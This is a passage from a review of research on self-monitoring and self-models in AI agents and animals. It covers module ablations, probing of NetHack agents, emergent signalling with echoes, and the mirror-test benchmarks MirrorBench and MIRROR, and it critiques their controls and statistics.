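| Add-on modules | 37,400 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Modules with random targets | about 37,400 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Modules wired into decisions | 38,400 | not run | 1.56 | 0.84 | 1.08 |

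The add-on modules gave no significant benefit in any condition. Their outputs had become almost constant. In one seed that Xie examined closely, confidence stayed around 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.002, even when the agent died. Felt duration changed the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, only between 0.99009 and 0.99027. When Xie shifted confidence by 0.5, the agent's actions hardly changed, so the agent had learned to ignore the confidence signal.

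According to Xie, this happens because the modules compute their outputs from the agent's internal states, which already contain the information. The training signal probably contributes too. Only the surprise measure and the prediction of future states had their own targets. The confidence value had no target, such as the chance of being caught soon, so it was unlikely to become informative. Phua, by contrast, trained confidence directly on whether the agent's answers were right.

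In the other design, the modules' outputs affect decisions directly. Low confidence makes the agent explore more during training, surprise triggers sharing through the workspace, and the predicted future state goes straight into the part that chooses actions. Xie reports the differences in the changing world after 50,000 steps as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. The *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference:

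| Higher score | Lower score | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired-in modules (1.08) | Add-on modules (0.90) | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| No modules (1.03) | Add-on modules (0.90) | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Wired-in modules (1.08) | No modules (1.03) | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Larger, no modules (1.18) | Wired-in modules (1.08) | 0.27 | 0.40 |

None of these differences reaches the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. Wiring the modules in may have undone some harm from the add-on design, in which training the modules perhaps pulled the shared networks away from the main task. Xie states that the results do not show an advantage over having no self-monitoring. The clearest difference, which Xie does not test, is between the larger agent and the add-on agent. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that the larger agent did better, with *d* of about 0.89 and *p* of about 0.01 before correction for multiple comparisons.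 With a similar number of weights, enlarging the main networks worked better than adding modules that the agent did not use.

Xie also tested each connection on its own. The agent that used its predicted future states in its decisions scored 1.04, compared with 0.96 for confidence alone and 0.94 for surprise alone. Xie concludes that the predictions contributed most to the improvement over add-ons. However, these differences are not significant either, and the prediction connection doubles the number of inputs to the part that chooses actions. Xie notes that feeding in the same number of random values would show whether the content of the predictions matters.

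Only the add-on design was tested in a two-dimensional version of the world. After 10,000 steps, the agents with modules had eaten 0.041 pieces of food per death (about one piece every 24 deaths), and those without had eaten 0.057 (about one every 18). The reported spreads suggest that the modules reduced performance, but these agents had barely learned to survive, so they are a poor test of what self-monitoring adds.

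### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is whether the self-signal gives the agent information it would otherwise struggle to get. In the ball games it does, because the second board tracks a spotlight that is hard to find in the noise. In Xie's world, the signal summarizes what the agent's networks already represent. A summary can still reduce the work a network has to do, as Wilterson and Graziano's map did, but only if it is good and the agent has a reason to use it. Xie's null result is therefore evidence about modules trained this way, and a module trained to predict the agent's own mistakes might do better.

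The choice of comparison matters just as much. The pain agents look impressive compared with agents that receive only a food reward, but ordinary when the comparison is with agents that have an aspiration level. Xie's wired-in modules look promising compared with the add-ons, but the larger agent without any modules scored higher than both. In each case, the weaker comparison alone would have supported self-monitoring.

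However, Petrowski and Gašić searched for the best settings for every type of agent, while Xie describes a single set of training settings. Petrowski and Gašić's results therefore show how well each design can do after a long search, and Xie's show how well it does without one. Wired-in modules might need a different learning rate from a plain network, and Xie's study would not have revealed this.

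A useful control for all of these experiments would give an agent another agent's self-signal. In the ball game, the second board could replay the spotlight's movements from another game. The agent would have the same size and the same kind of input, and would lack only information about itself. Any advantage of the real signal over the replayed one would come from that information.

More seeds would help too. Xie's results are compatible with wired-in modules doing anything from lowering food per death by about 0.16 to raising it by about 0.26, compared with no modules, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile benefit. An experimenter needs about 64 seeds in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (*d* = 0.5), which is feasible for agents with fewer than 40,000 weights.

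## Looking for self-models that nobody built in

Phua and Xie gave their agents self-monitoring parts before training began. Other researchers train an agent on an ordinary task, with no module for representing itself and no reward for doing so, and then search the trained agent for a self-model. They may train a probe to read facts about the agent from its internal states, or change the agent's inputs and see whether it behaves as a system with a self-model would. Any self-model they find came from the task and the training, and if the training included no human text, the agent can't have copied it from people.

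Finding a self-model is less significant if the task requires one. An agent that has to report its own position, for example, will store that position. A self-model the agent didn't need would be more interesting, but it is harder to tell apart from stray information that the agent never uses.

### Where the player is

In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) studied whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces early forms of a self-model and a world model as a by-product. Their agents played small levels of the dungeon game NetHack. The study starts from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that core consciousness, a basic sense of self in the present, comes from integrating these two models.

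Each level is a room of 15 by 15 squares. The agent starts on a random square and has to find a staircase. It gains 1 point for reaching the staircase and loses 0.001 for every step. Some rooms contain three monsters, some contain 15 invisible traps that teleport the agent to a random square, and some contain both and are also dark. The researchers did not reward the agent for knowing where it was. After training, they recorded its internal activity and true position at 230,000 moments. They trained probes on 200,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

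The first agents saw the whole map, so their position was already in the input. Later agents had a memory and saw only a small square centred on themselves. Immertreu and colleagues also left out positions close to the walls, where the view would give the location away. The best probes then named the agent's row or column correctly this often:

| Room | View of 5 × 5 squares (chance 9.1%) | View of 3 × 3 squares (chance 7.7%) |
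|---|---|---|
| Empty | 37.4% | 59.7% |
| Monsters | 67.4% | 54.7% |
| Traps | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| Monsters and traps, dark | 30.4% | 30.4% |

The view looks much the same throughout the middle of the room, so the probes must have drawn on the agent's memory. However, the chance levels make the result look stronger than it is, because they assume that the agent visits every row and column equally often. If an agent spent 30% of its time in one column, a probe could score 30% by always naming that column. Running the same probe on an untrained network with the same views would show how much of the information training had added.

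Immertreu and colleagues trained each probe ten times on the same agent, and its accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. They did not retrain the agents, so the differences between rooms may be quirks of individual agents.

It is also unclear whether a position belongs to a self-model, since "I am in column 4" and "there is a player in column 4" describe the same object in the same square. Immertreu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet separated the self-model from the world model, and note that Damasio ties the self-model to stable internal sensations. They suggest giving future agents internal variables, such as the character's health, and making rewards depend on them. They do not present their results as evidence of consciousness.

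### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that the information is in the agent's internal state, but the agent may never use it. Suppose an agent remembers its last twenty moves to avoid walking back and forth, and it touched a wall during those moves. A probe could add up the moves since then to find the agent's distance from the wall, which the agent itself never computed. Probes with three layers can do more of this kind of computation than probes with one, and they scored 2 to 8 percentage points higher on the agents' long-term memory.

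To show that the agent uses the information, an experimenter has to change it. If the agent is in column 4 and remembers a staircase in column 8, it should go right. The experimenter could alter the numbers that encode its position, and nothing else, until the probe reads column 12. An agent that relies on those numbers should now go left. Li and colleagues did this kind of experiment in 2022 on a network trained on the board game Othello. Immertreu and colleagues recommend such experiments but did not do one.

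Low probe scores are also hard to interpret. In the rooms with traps, the first agents received the whole map as input, including their own position, but the probes scored only 8.0–8.8%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. These scores may reflect weak probes rather than missing information.

### Messages about the sender

A signalling game makes it easier to test whether agents use information about themselves, because the experimenter can intercept and change their messages. For *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Zengqing Wu and Chuan Xiao trained pairs of agents that began without any shared code. Each agent has a private state (0, 1 or 2), which it sees only at the first of ten steps, and a context number from 0 to 5. At every step, it sends one of seven tokens, one of which means silence, and chooses two actions. One action depends on its own state and the other on its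 partner's:

correct action = (state + own context + step) mod 3

For example, at step 3, an agent with context 4 whose partner is in state 2 should choose (2 + 4 + 3) mod 3 = 0. Without messages, it can only guess its partner's state. Both agents receive the same team reward, so each gains when the other acts correctly. Each agent has its own recurrent network. Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs in every main condition, and each pair had its own seeds.

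They count a token as being about its sender if it meets three criteria, two of which use mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Three equally likely states have log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits of uncertainty. Suppose an agent sends token A in states 0 and 1, and token B in state 2. Token A is sent two times out of three and leaves two equally likely states, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Token B leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so the token carries 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits about its sender's state. It carries no information about the partner's state, which is independent of the sender's.

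With *m* for the token, *s* for a state and *c* for the sender's context, the criteria are:

- *I*(*m*; own *s*) is much larger than *I*(*m*; partner's *s*).
- *I*(*m*; *c* | own *s*) is close to zero, so the sender uses the same code in every context. An agent that sent A in even contexts and B in odd ones, while in the same state, would fail.
- Removing the messages makes the pair perform much worse.

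Messages raised the share of correct actions about the partner's state from 33.3% to 91.1%. In three contexts that the agents had never met in training, tokens carried an average of 0.144 bits about the sender's state and 0.004 about the partner's, which Wu and Xiao describe as comparable to the values in familiar contexts. The ratio of the two averages is about 36, below the pass mark of 100 they had set, but the tokens still clearly carried more information about the sender than about the partner. The amounts are small presumably because the agents are usually silent. A sender that named its state perfectly at one step in ten would average only 0.158 bits. The code carried over to the new contexts, but the agents' actions there were no better than chance.

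Each sender-receiver pair developed its own code. When Wu and Xiao combined senders and receivers from different seeds, messages lowered performance in 51 of 90 combinations, because each receiver decoded the tokens using its original pair's code.

The agents talk about themselves almost entirely because of the task, as Wu and Xiao acknowledge. An agent's own state is the only useful thing it knows that its partner doesn't. The task also largely explains what the agents remember. A probe read each agent's own state from its memory with 100% accuracy at all ten steps, but the agent needed that state to act at every step. The agents' code contains nothing like the word "I". With only one partner, the receiver always knows who is speaking.

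### An echo that may be wrong

The more informative experiment adds an echo, a copy of the agent's own last message that arrives one step later. During training, a random token replaces one in four messages in transit. The partner receives this token, and the echo shows it to the sender. Sending a token also carries a small penalty, so an agent should speak only when it expects the message to help.

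After a corrupted echo, agents were on average 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak than after a clean one. The increase appeared in all ten seeds, though the smallest was 1.4 points. The partner, which had received the corrupted message, hardly changed how often it spoke (0.1 points). The effect stayed the same when Wu and Xiao blocked the partner's messages and left the echo, but disappeared when they blocked the echo.

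In a larger test with interference only at the third step, the increase was 14.1 points. The paper lists 0.000 for clean echoes, so the agents apparently stayed silent at that step unless something had gone wrong. Even after a corruption, they spoke more than 20% of the time in only three seeds, about 9.5% in five and less than 2% in two.

Wu and Xiao argue that the agent compares the echo with what it intended to say. In one version of this test, the partner received a wrong token and the echo showed that token. In another, the partner received the right token and only the echo was wrong. Speaking rose by 14.1 points in both. They take this to rule out a comparison between the echo and the token actually sent. But in both versions, the sender receives an echo at the next step that differs from its message. It has no other information about what its partner received, so it could not have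 responded differently to the two versions.

The agent must still compare the echo with something inside itself. That could be a stored intention, but an agent that remembers its state and has a fixed code can also work out what it would have said. A probe recovered the intended token with 100% accuracy, which is consistent with both possibilities.

Surprisingly, when the partner really had received a wrong token and the sender spoke again, the sender repeated the wrong token 39% of the time and its original token only 5% of the time. Choosing at random among seven tokens would give 14% for each. A person correcting a misheard word would repeat the intended word. Wu and Xiao conclude that the mismatch determines whether the agent speaks, while the echo largely determines what it says. The partners may have learned to treat the repeated wrong token as a correction, but how this code works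 is unclear.

### Controls for the echo

To compare kinds of feedback, Wu and Xiao forced a mismatch at the third step and calculated how much the agent's probability of speaking changed. The table gives these changes in percentage points. They are larger than the 11.8 points above because the method is different, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Feedback during training | Seeds | Gain in accuracy about partner from messages | Change in speaking, own token altered | Change in speaking, partner's token altered |
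|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own echo | 10 | 54.2 | 23.1 | −0.1 |
| No echo | 10 | 52.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Echo from another episode | 10 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Both tokens, unlabelled | 5 | 52.2 | 23.5 | 7.0 |

Agents without an echo learned to communicate almost as well but did not react to mismatches. Removing the echo takes away information about the agent's message and also leaves one input line constantly silent, so either change could explain the result.

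The echo from another episode separates these explanations. Each agent received a token that it had sent at the same step of a different game. The line carried the same tokens as often as a real echo, but they were unrelated to the current message. The agents learned to ignore it. This was expected, since attending to an irrelevant line earns no reward, but it shows that the agents with a real echo weren't simply responding to any unusual token.

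In the unlabelled condition, the agent's own token and its partner's arrived in random order, like the two markers on the ring. The agents reacted more strongly to changes in their own token, so they had learned to tell the two apart to some degree. They could have done this by remembering what they had sent or by relying on vocabulary. If one agent uses tokens 1 to 3 and its partner uses 4 to 6, each can recognise its own tokens without remembering anything about the current game. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that the experiment doesn't determine which rule the agents learned. Pairs that share one vocabulary would provide a stricter test.

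A further control measures whether the extra message helps the partner. Wu and Xiao delivered a wrong token, let the sender respond, and then changed only the partner's copy of the response. The partner received either the real response or a token that the same sender had used in another game. The value of the repair is the partner's gain in accuracy from the real response, minus the same gain when nothing had gone wrong:

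| Step at which the altered token was sent | Increase in speaking (points) | Value of the repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Second step | 36.0 | 25.0 |
| Third step | 16.2 | 7.9 |
| Fourth step | 2.6 | 1.1 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The agents spoke up more when a correction was worth more, but they may not have judged the particular mistake. An agent that had learned only that late messages rarely help would also speak up less later on. Ordinary communication also accounts for part of the benefit. In a version with normal noise, the repair was worth 11.1 points to partners of agents with an echo, but the same calculation gave about 6 points for agents with no echo or an unrelated one.

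In the last control, one agent's state changed in 40% of episodes, after it had already sent messages about the old state. Agents trained from five seeds learned this version. When the state stayed the same, the sender spoke 38.3% of the time after a correct transmission and 53.5% after a wrong one. When the state had changed, it spoke about 91% of the time whether the transmission had been correct or wrong. Wu and Xiao also examined cases where the old token, the echoed token and the token for the new state all differed. In these cases, the sender gave the new token a probability of 99.9%, and its partner's actions soon shifted towards the new state.

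These agents therefore did not follow a fixed rule of repeating the old message or copying the echo. But Wu and Xiao add that one would expect this result if the agents chose tokens based almost entirely on the current state and hardly at all on the echo. The agents' behaviour can be described simply as speaking when their partner's information about them is probably wrong, whether because of noise or a change of state.

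### How much the task supplied

A critic can object that the experimenters built the monitoring loop themselves. They supplied a line that carries the agent's own output, added noise that made the line worth reading, and rewarded the sender when its partner acted correctly. The incentive is strong. In the final phase of training, a partner that switches from a wrong action to a right one adds 0.5 points per step to the reward both agents receive, which is twenty times the maximum penalty for sending a token (0.025 points).

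The penalty for speaking also matters because, without it, an agent could repeat its state at every step, and its partner would recover from errors without anyone detecting them. The penalty gives the agent a reason to correct selectively. It also makes the correction measurable, since an agent that always speaks can't speak more after an error. Wu and Xiao say that neither the task nor the architecture alone predicts the monitoring. This is true only if the echo does not count as part of the task.

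Wu and Xiao reply that a thermometer responds to temperature but cannot detect and correct a wrong reading, whereas the agents can detect a wrong message and respond to it. A thermostat also corrects deviations, but nobody credits it with monitoring itself. Wu and Xiao answer that a person sets the thermostat's target, while the agents learned theirs. Nobody told them which token should stand for which state, and different pairs settled on different codes. The controls partly support this answer, because the experimenters also did not tell the agents in the unlabelled condition which token was their own.

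Where a target comes from doesn't change what the loop does with it. A thermostat that learned its owner's favourite temperature would still only compare two temperatures. A better reason to distinguish the agents from a thermostat is that they track their own output, rather than the state of the room, and change their behaviour when that output goes wrong. This is a minimal form of self-monitoring in the functional sense, and it developed in a setting that made it possible and rewarded it. It seems to be a regular outcome in that setting, since ten successes in ten seeds would happen only about one time in twenty if the true rate were 74%.

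### Twelve ideas that failed

In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) worked in the opposite direction, adding parts to a very small network until a probe could detect that the network had recently acted. The network has an internal state of 192 numbers and predicts the next values of four wave-like signals. In most stages, it also produces an action that changes one of the signals. Some stages train the network directly to record whether it is acting, so the study is only partly a search for a self-model that nobody built in.

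Ye's main claim is that a network can use its own action in its predictions without holding a readable record of it. When Ye disconnected the action, a network whose actions had come from its own state recovered 74.8% of its earlier accuracy, compared with 57.2% for a matched control whose actions were random but had the same statistics. In another experiment, a probe recognised only 12.3% of the moments in the 50 steps after an action had ended.

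These two findings don't yet establish the claim, because they come from different set-ups. The first network's actions depended on its own state and its recurrent weights were untrained, whereas the second network acted at random and had trained recurrent weights. The experiments also examine different times, which matters because once an action has ended and no longer affects the signal, there is little reason to expect the network to retain information about it.

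The share of recognised moments rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network one more input, a running trace of its recent actions. The trace keeps 95% of its value at each step, so about 8% remains 50 steps after an action ends. Ye compares the trace to proprioception, the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving. But the trace is almost the answer itself, so the improvement shows that the network can keep information it receives, not that it discovered anything about itself.

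In another experiment, Ye trained both kinds of network to record whether they were currently acting, and they reached accuracies of 95.3% and 91.9%. After Ye removed this training signal, accuracy was 94.9% in the network whose actions came from its own state and 53.9% in the control. Ye infers that a network keeps a self-representation only while it is useful for prediction. However, Ye froze all the weights when removing the signal, so neither network could have unlearned anything. The control may instead have depended on constant readjustment during training.

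Ye also lists twelve hypotheses that failed, a kind of result that researchers seldom publish:

| What Ye tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| A fully connected layer, to separate self from world | The two overlapped about as much as by chance |
| A stronger action, to leave a clearer record | Recognition of recent action rose by 1.9 points |
| A slow running average, to preserve the record | Recognition stayed at or below 34% |
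| A more complex probe, to find a weak signal | Recognition fell to 1.4% |
| Predicting text by the character, to learn a rare "i" | It predicted none of them correctly |
| Removing the training signal for recent action | Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% |
| Detecting another agent through one signal | Recognition stayed below 3% |
| Learning perception and action together | No learning rate did best on both of Ye's measures |
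| Gumbel-Softmax, a method for learning discrete choices | Successive actions were almost unrelated |
| Learning movement on a grid from prediction errors | The agent settled into nearly constant actions |
| Predicting only what a world model left unexplained | The network learned to detect stillness instead |
| Comparing actions with alternatives on a grid, with pauses | Training collapsed, as pauses left nothing to compare |

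Some of these results reflect failures of method more than they provide evidence about self-models. A complex probe should be able to do at least as well as a simple one, so its 1.4% suggests that it trained badly, though Ye takes the score as a sign that the information was absent. A fall from 80% to 70% also leaves most of the record in place, and Ye accepts that perception and action can sometimes be learned together.

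Ye calls all twelve hypotheses falsified, but nearly all the results come from a single seed. A method that worked in half of all training runs would fail in a single run half the time. Another reason for caution is that the first version of the paper had programming errors in two methods for training actions. Ye corrected the errors and reran both methods with five seeds. The other failures would need similar repetition before anyone could treat them as limits on what small networks can learn about themselves.

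## Mirror tests and games of finding oneself

A mirror test examines a system's behaviour, whereas probes are used to look for a self-model inside its network. In the test, the system can see some fact about itself only in a reflection, and the experimenter watches whether it acts on that fact. Researchers first used such tests on animals, and they still disagree about what it shows when an animal passes.

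### A mark that only a mirror shows

In 1970, Gordon Gallup let chimpanzees get used to a mirror for about ten days. He then anaesthetised them and put an odourless dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear, where they couldn't see it directly. After waking, the chimpanzees rarely touched the marks, but they did so much more often once Gallup brought the mirror back. An animal passes this mark test if it tries to remove a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror.

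An animal may be able to pass the mirror test without a concept of itself. It could learn that movements in the mirror match the movements it feels, and then use the mirror to inspect its body. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which monkeys passed after being trained to match what they saw in the mirror with where they felt their bodies to be. An animal might also recognise itself but fail the test because it doesn't care about the mark.

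The hardest case is the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, published in 2019, reports that marked wrasses tried to scrape the mark off only when they could see it in a mirror. It offers three readings: the scraping isn't directed at the fish's own body, so the fish fail the test; they pass and are self-aware; or they pass, but passing doesn't show that they are self-aware. Anyone who prefers the first reading has to explain why scraping counts as self-directed in mammals but not in fish.

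*Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (de Waal, 2019) argues that the fish fell short of self-recognition, because their behaviour was ambiguous and the marks irritated the skin. It places them nearer to monkeys than to apes, and rejects the idea that a species either has self-awareness or lacks it. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports a later test of new fish. All 14 scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark there, but only with a mirror present. Irritation alone can't explain the scraping, though it might add to the effect of seeing the mark.

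In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) later tested what the fish had learned by showing wrasses photographs. Fish that had never seen a mirror often attacked pictures of both themselves and strangers. After passing the mirror test, they became less aggressive towards their own picture and towards their own face on a stranger's body, but not towards a stranger's face on their own body. A photograph doesn't move with the fish, so matching movements can't fully explain this change. The fish may still have learned only that one particular face is harmless. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, still call animal self-awareness controversial.

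### Robots and mirrored Pong

Critics suspect that animals pass mirror tests by matching movements, an ability that engineers can give a robot. The robot in *Robot self/other distinction* learned to match its arm movements with what its camera saw before it had ever looked in a mirror. In front of a mirror, it can use the same matching to pick out its reflection. We know the robot passes this way because its makers built it to match movements.

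A claim about a video game has much less evidence behind it. In *Learning Shared Dynamics with Meta-World Models*, Wu, Li and Wang (2018) trained networks on the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball, and on altered versions of it, including a mirror image. Each version had its own network, which compressed a picture into 32 numbers and restored it. The versions shared a second network, which predicted the next picture from the numbers and the player's action.

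Wu and colleagues then compressed a picture from ordinary Pong and restored it with the network for the mirrored game. The result was close to the correct mirrored picture. They concluded that agents with this model pass the mirror test because the model predicts what an action will do in the mirrored world and so distinguishes the controlled paddle from the opponent's.

In this study, an agent that moved at random produced the training data, and no agent faced a mirror. The evidence consists of errors in predicted and restored pictures. Low errors show that the networks had found a common description of two games. Wu and colleagues could have shown that the model distinguishes the player's paddle by changing only the action and checking that the prediction for that paddle changed while the prediction for the opponent's paddle stayed the same. Even that wouldn't show that an agent uses the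 information.

### Moving a hand to a mark

Recent tests use vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) came closest to Gallup's procedure. A model sees a simulated scene with a mirror, a body with a mark on it, and a hand. It moves the hand one step at a time in any of six directions and succeeds if the hand reaches the mark in at most ten steps more than the shortest route needs.

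The scene is the same at all four levels of difficulty, but the instructions give less help at each. At the easiest level, they mention the mirror and include a template for reasoning about it. The second level drops the template, and the third no longer mentions the mirror. The hardest also leaves out the fact that the mark is on the model's own body.

Averaged over the levels, people succeeded every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate of the 18 models, at 17.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 15.5%. Random movements succeeded 1.5% of the time. But Claude came only sixth among the models when Guo and colleagues averaged all four of their measures. One of these compares the hand's final distance from the mark with its starting distance:

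completion = 1 − (final distance − threshold) / (starting distance − threshold)

If the hand starts 11 units away and has to come within 1, ending 6 units away gives a completion of 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, and ending 13 units away gives 1 − 12/10 = −0.2. Claude averaged −0.197, so its hand typically finished farther from the mark than it started. Only 46.4% of its steps brought the hand closer, compared with 48.5% for random movements and 59.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

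The models' low scores could reflect a fundamental limitation in self-referential understanding, as Guo and colleagues conclude, or just difficulty controlling the hand. Models did much worse than people even at the easiest level, where the instructions explain most of what they need to understand about the mirror. A model that can't steer a hand to a target in plain view will also fail when the target is in a mirror. Repeating the task with the mark directly visible would show how much of the failure comes from having to use the reflection.

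### A hidden colour and three cubes

MIRROR, a benchmark that Ziliotto and colleagues released in May 2026, requires less precise movement. The model controls a humanoid robot in a simulated room and sees from the robot's viewpoint, with the robot's body visible only in a mirror. At each step, it can move forward or back, turn 30 degrees left or right, or finish. It has to find a mirror, work out the colour of its body from the reflection, walk to whichever of three cubes has the same colour, and finish there. A model that hasn't chosen a cube after 100 steps fails.

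The mirror has no label or frame, but the instructions tell the model to identify its body colour "using mirror evidence". The models therefore don't have to discover that a reflection could help them, only where it is and whose it is. The benchmark has five conditions:

- The room contains the mirror and the cubes.
- The mirror is gone, and everything else stays the same, including the instructions.
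- The mirror is back, but the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task, opens by telling the model that it is a robot of some other colour.
- Between one and six other robots move around the room. Some may have the same colour as the model's own robot.
- The room is cluttered, other robots sometimes block the reflection, and there is no cube to choose. The model explores and finishes with a statement of its colour.

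Eight models each played 21 episodes in every condition, 840 in all. A random choice of cube is right one time in three. In the cluttered room, picking at random from the ten colour names would be right one time in ten. These are the shares of episodes that each model got right:

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False colour | Other robots | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.905 | 0.524 | 0.143 | 0.667 | 0.476 |
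| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.714 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.667 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.571 | 0.048 | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.095 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.571 | 0.095 | 0.286 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.524 | 0.190 | 0.524 | 0.381 | 0.238 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.429 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.714 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.429 | 0.095 | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.190 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.095 | 0.000 | 0.238 | 0.333 | 0.000 |

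With 21 episodes, a score near the middle of the range has a standard error of about 0.11, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference. The scores also cover only models available by May 2026, and the newest of these, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February, may already be behind later ones. Comparing Sonnet 4.6's 0.905 with Sonnet 4.5's 17.0% on MirrorBench doesn't show progress, because the two tasks require different things.

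### What happens without the mirror

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 19 of 21 episodes with the mirror and in 11 of 21 without it. Without the mirror, nothing it could see revealed its colour, so those 11 successes must have come from luck or some shortcut. The score with the mirror is therefore not enough on its own to show near-perfect self-identification.

Luck is a reasonable explanation. A model guessing among three cubes would get at least 11 out of 21 right about 5.6% of the time. Three of the eight models chose a cube in all or nearly all of their no-mirror episodes, and the chance that at least one of three guessers would do this well is about 16%. The combined results are also consistent with guessing. Excluding Ministral, which never succeeded without the mirror, the other seven models chose a cube in 95 no-mirror episodes and were right in 31 (33%). With the mirror,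 they chose a cube in 127 episodes and were right in 87 (69%).

The control lets one estimate how often Claude actually used the mirror. Suppose it knows its colour in a share *r* of episodes and otherwise guesses correctly at a rate *g*. Its score is then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *g* = 0.905

If *g* is one third, *r* is 0.86. If *g* is 0.524, Claude's score without the mirror, *r* is 0.80. Claude still seems to have used the reflection for most of its choices, and a gap as large as 19 against 11 would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, using its own no-mirror score as *g* gives an *r* of only 0.08. It scored above chance with the mirror, at 0.429, but almost as high without it.

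A low score without the mirror can partly reflect caution. The instructions tell the model to keep exploring if it is uncertain, but running out of steps counts as a failure. Without the mirror, a model that followed the instructions perfectly would never choose a cube and would score 0, while a model that guessed every time would average 0.333. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.048 partly because it chose a cube in only four of its 21 no-mirror episodes. Comparing raw scores with and without the mirror therefore exaggerates how much the mirror helps a cautious model. This is less of a problem for Gallup's control, because nobody had told the chimpanzees to look for a mark.

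### Colours named too soon

Ziliotto and colleagues also recorded whether a model named a colour for itself before any mirror evidence came into view, which they call confabulation. In episodes without a mirror, any colour a model named counts as confabulation, and this happened in 105 of 168 episodes (63%). Claude did it in all 21 of its episodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19 and Qwen in 16. The other four models each did it in between five and nine. The required format may explain some of this, because it has a field for the model's identity at every step. But a model could write "unknown" there, and the instructions forbid it to invent visual evidence.

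Claude named its true colour at least once in 76% of the no-mirror episodes but chose the right cube in only 52%, so it must have named more than one colour in some episodes. Naming the right colour is therefore even weaker evidence than choosing the right cube.

With the mirror present, models named a colour early in 35% of episodes, and Claude did so in 13 of 21. These figures may be too high. The published rates imply that the first colour Claude named was right in at least nine of the 13 episodes, which would happen less than 1% of the time if it were guessing among three options. Models also succeeded in half of the 28 episodes in which the benchmark's records show them finishing without seeing the mirror, compared with 18% when there was no mirror. Either the records missed some glimpses of the mirror, or the room revealed the colour in some other way. The first seems more likely, since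 choices in the room without a mirror were right no more often than guesses. The no-mirror rates don't depend on those records, so they are better evidence that models describe themselves without grounds.

Early naming happened in 38% of episodes with a false colour and in 35% with other robots. In the cluttered room it happened in only one of 168 episodes, but the task there never required the model to give its colour.

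### A false colour, other robots and clutter

Claude's score fell from 0.905 to 0.143 when the system prompt gave it a false colour, though it saw the mirror in all of these episodes. In eight of them, it named a wrong colour before seeing the mirror, and it corrected itself in only one of those eight. Without the false colour in the prompt, it named a wrong colour before seeing the mirror three times and corrected itself each time.

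Ziliotto and colleagues treat this condition as a test of whether a model relies on what it sees over a false statement about itself. It also tests how much the model defers to its system prompt. Developers train models to take system prompts seriously, and a model told that it is a red robot may treat this as a fact supplied by whoever runs the robot, or as a role to play. Either way, Claude could have seen a blue body in the mirror and still walked to the red cube. Putting the same false statement on a sign in the room would separate weak vision from deference to the system prompt. GPT-5.1 was unaffected, scoring 0.524 with and without the false colour.

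Other models named their true colour more often than they chose the right cube. In the 21 false-colour episodes, Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 20, but chose the right cube in seven, the wrong cube in eight and no cube in six. Ministral named its true colour in 16 but chose a cube in only six, five times correctly. Its low score seems to come mostly from failing to reach a cube and finish.

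With other robots in the room, Claude scored 0.667. This condition is meant to test whether a model can tell which reflected body moves when it moves. The score alone can't establish this, because some of the other robots may share the model's colour, and a model that mistook one of them for itself would still choose the right cube. A model may also recognise its reflection by position, since a robot squarely facing a mirror sees itself straight ahead. There is no version of this room without the mirror, so the score can only be compared with chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with other robots (0.714) than alone with the mirror (0.429), which is odd if their presence only makes the task harder. With them it took 43 steps on average, compared with 24 alone, and saw the mirror more often, so it may have done badly alone because it chose too quickly.

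The drop to 0.476 in the cluttered room isn't a straightforward measure of the effect of objects blocking the reflection, because the instructions ask the model only to explore the room and observe the other robots, and most failures were episodes in which it named no colour at all. Claude never named its own colour correctly before its last step, but it did so at the end in ten of 21 episodes. That is a fair result, given that random guessing would get about two right and the model was never directly asked for its colour.

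### Finding oneself in a video game

A mirror shows what an agent looks like. In many video games, the player first has to solve a more basic problem: finding out which figure on the screen the keys control. The two markers on a ring were a small version of this problem. De Freitas and colleagues built simple games around it for *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*. Several figures could be the player, and 124 people had to find out which one they controlled in order to play well.

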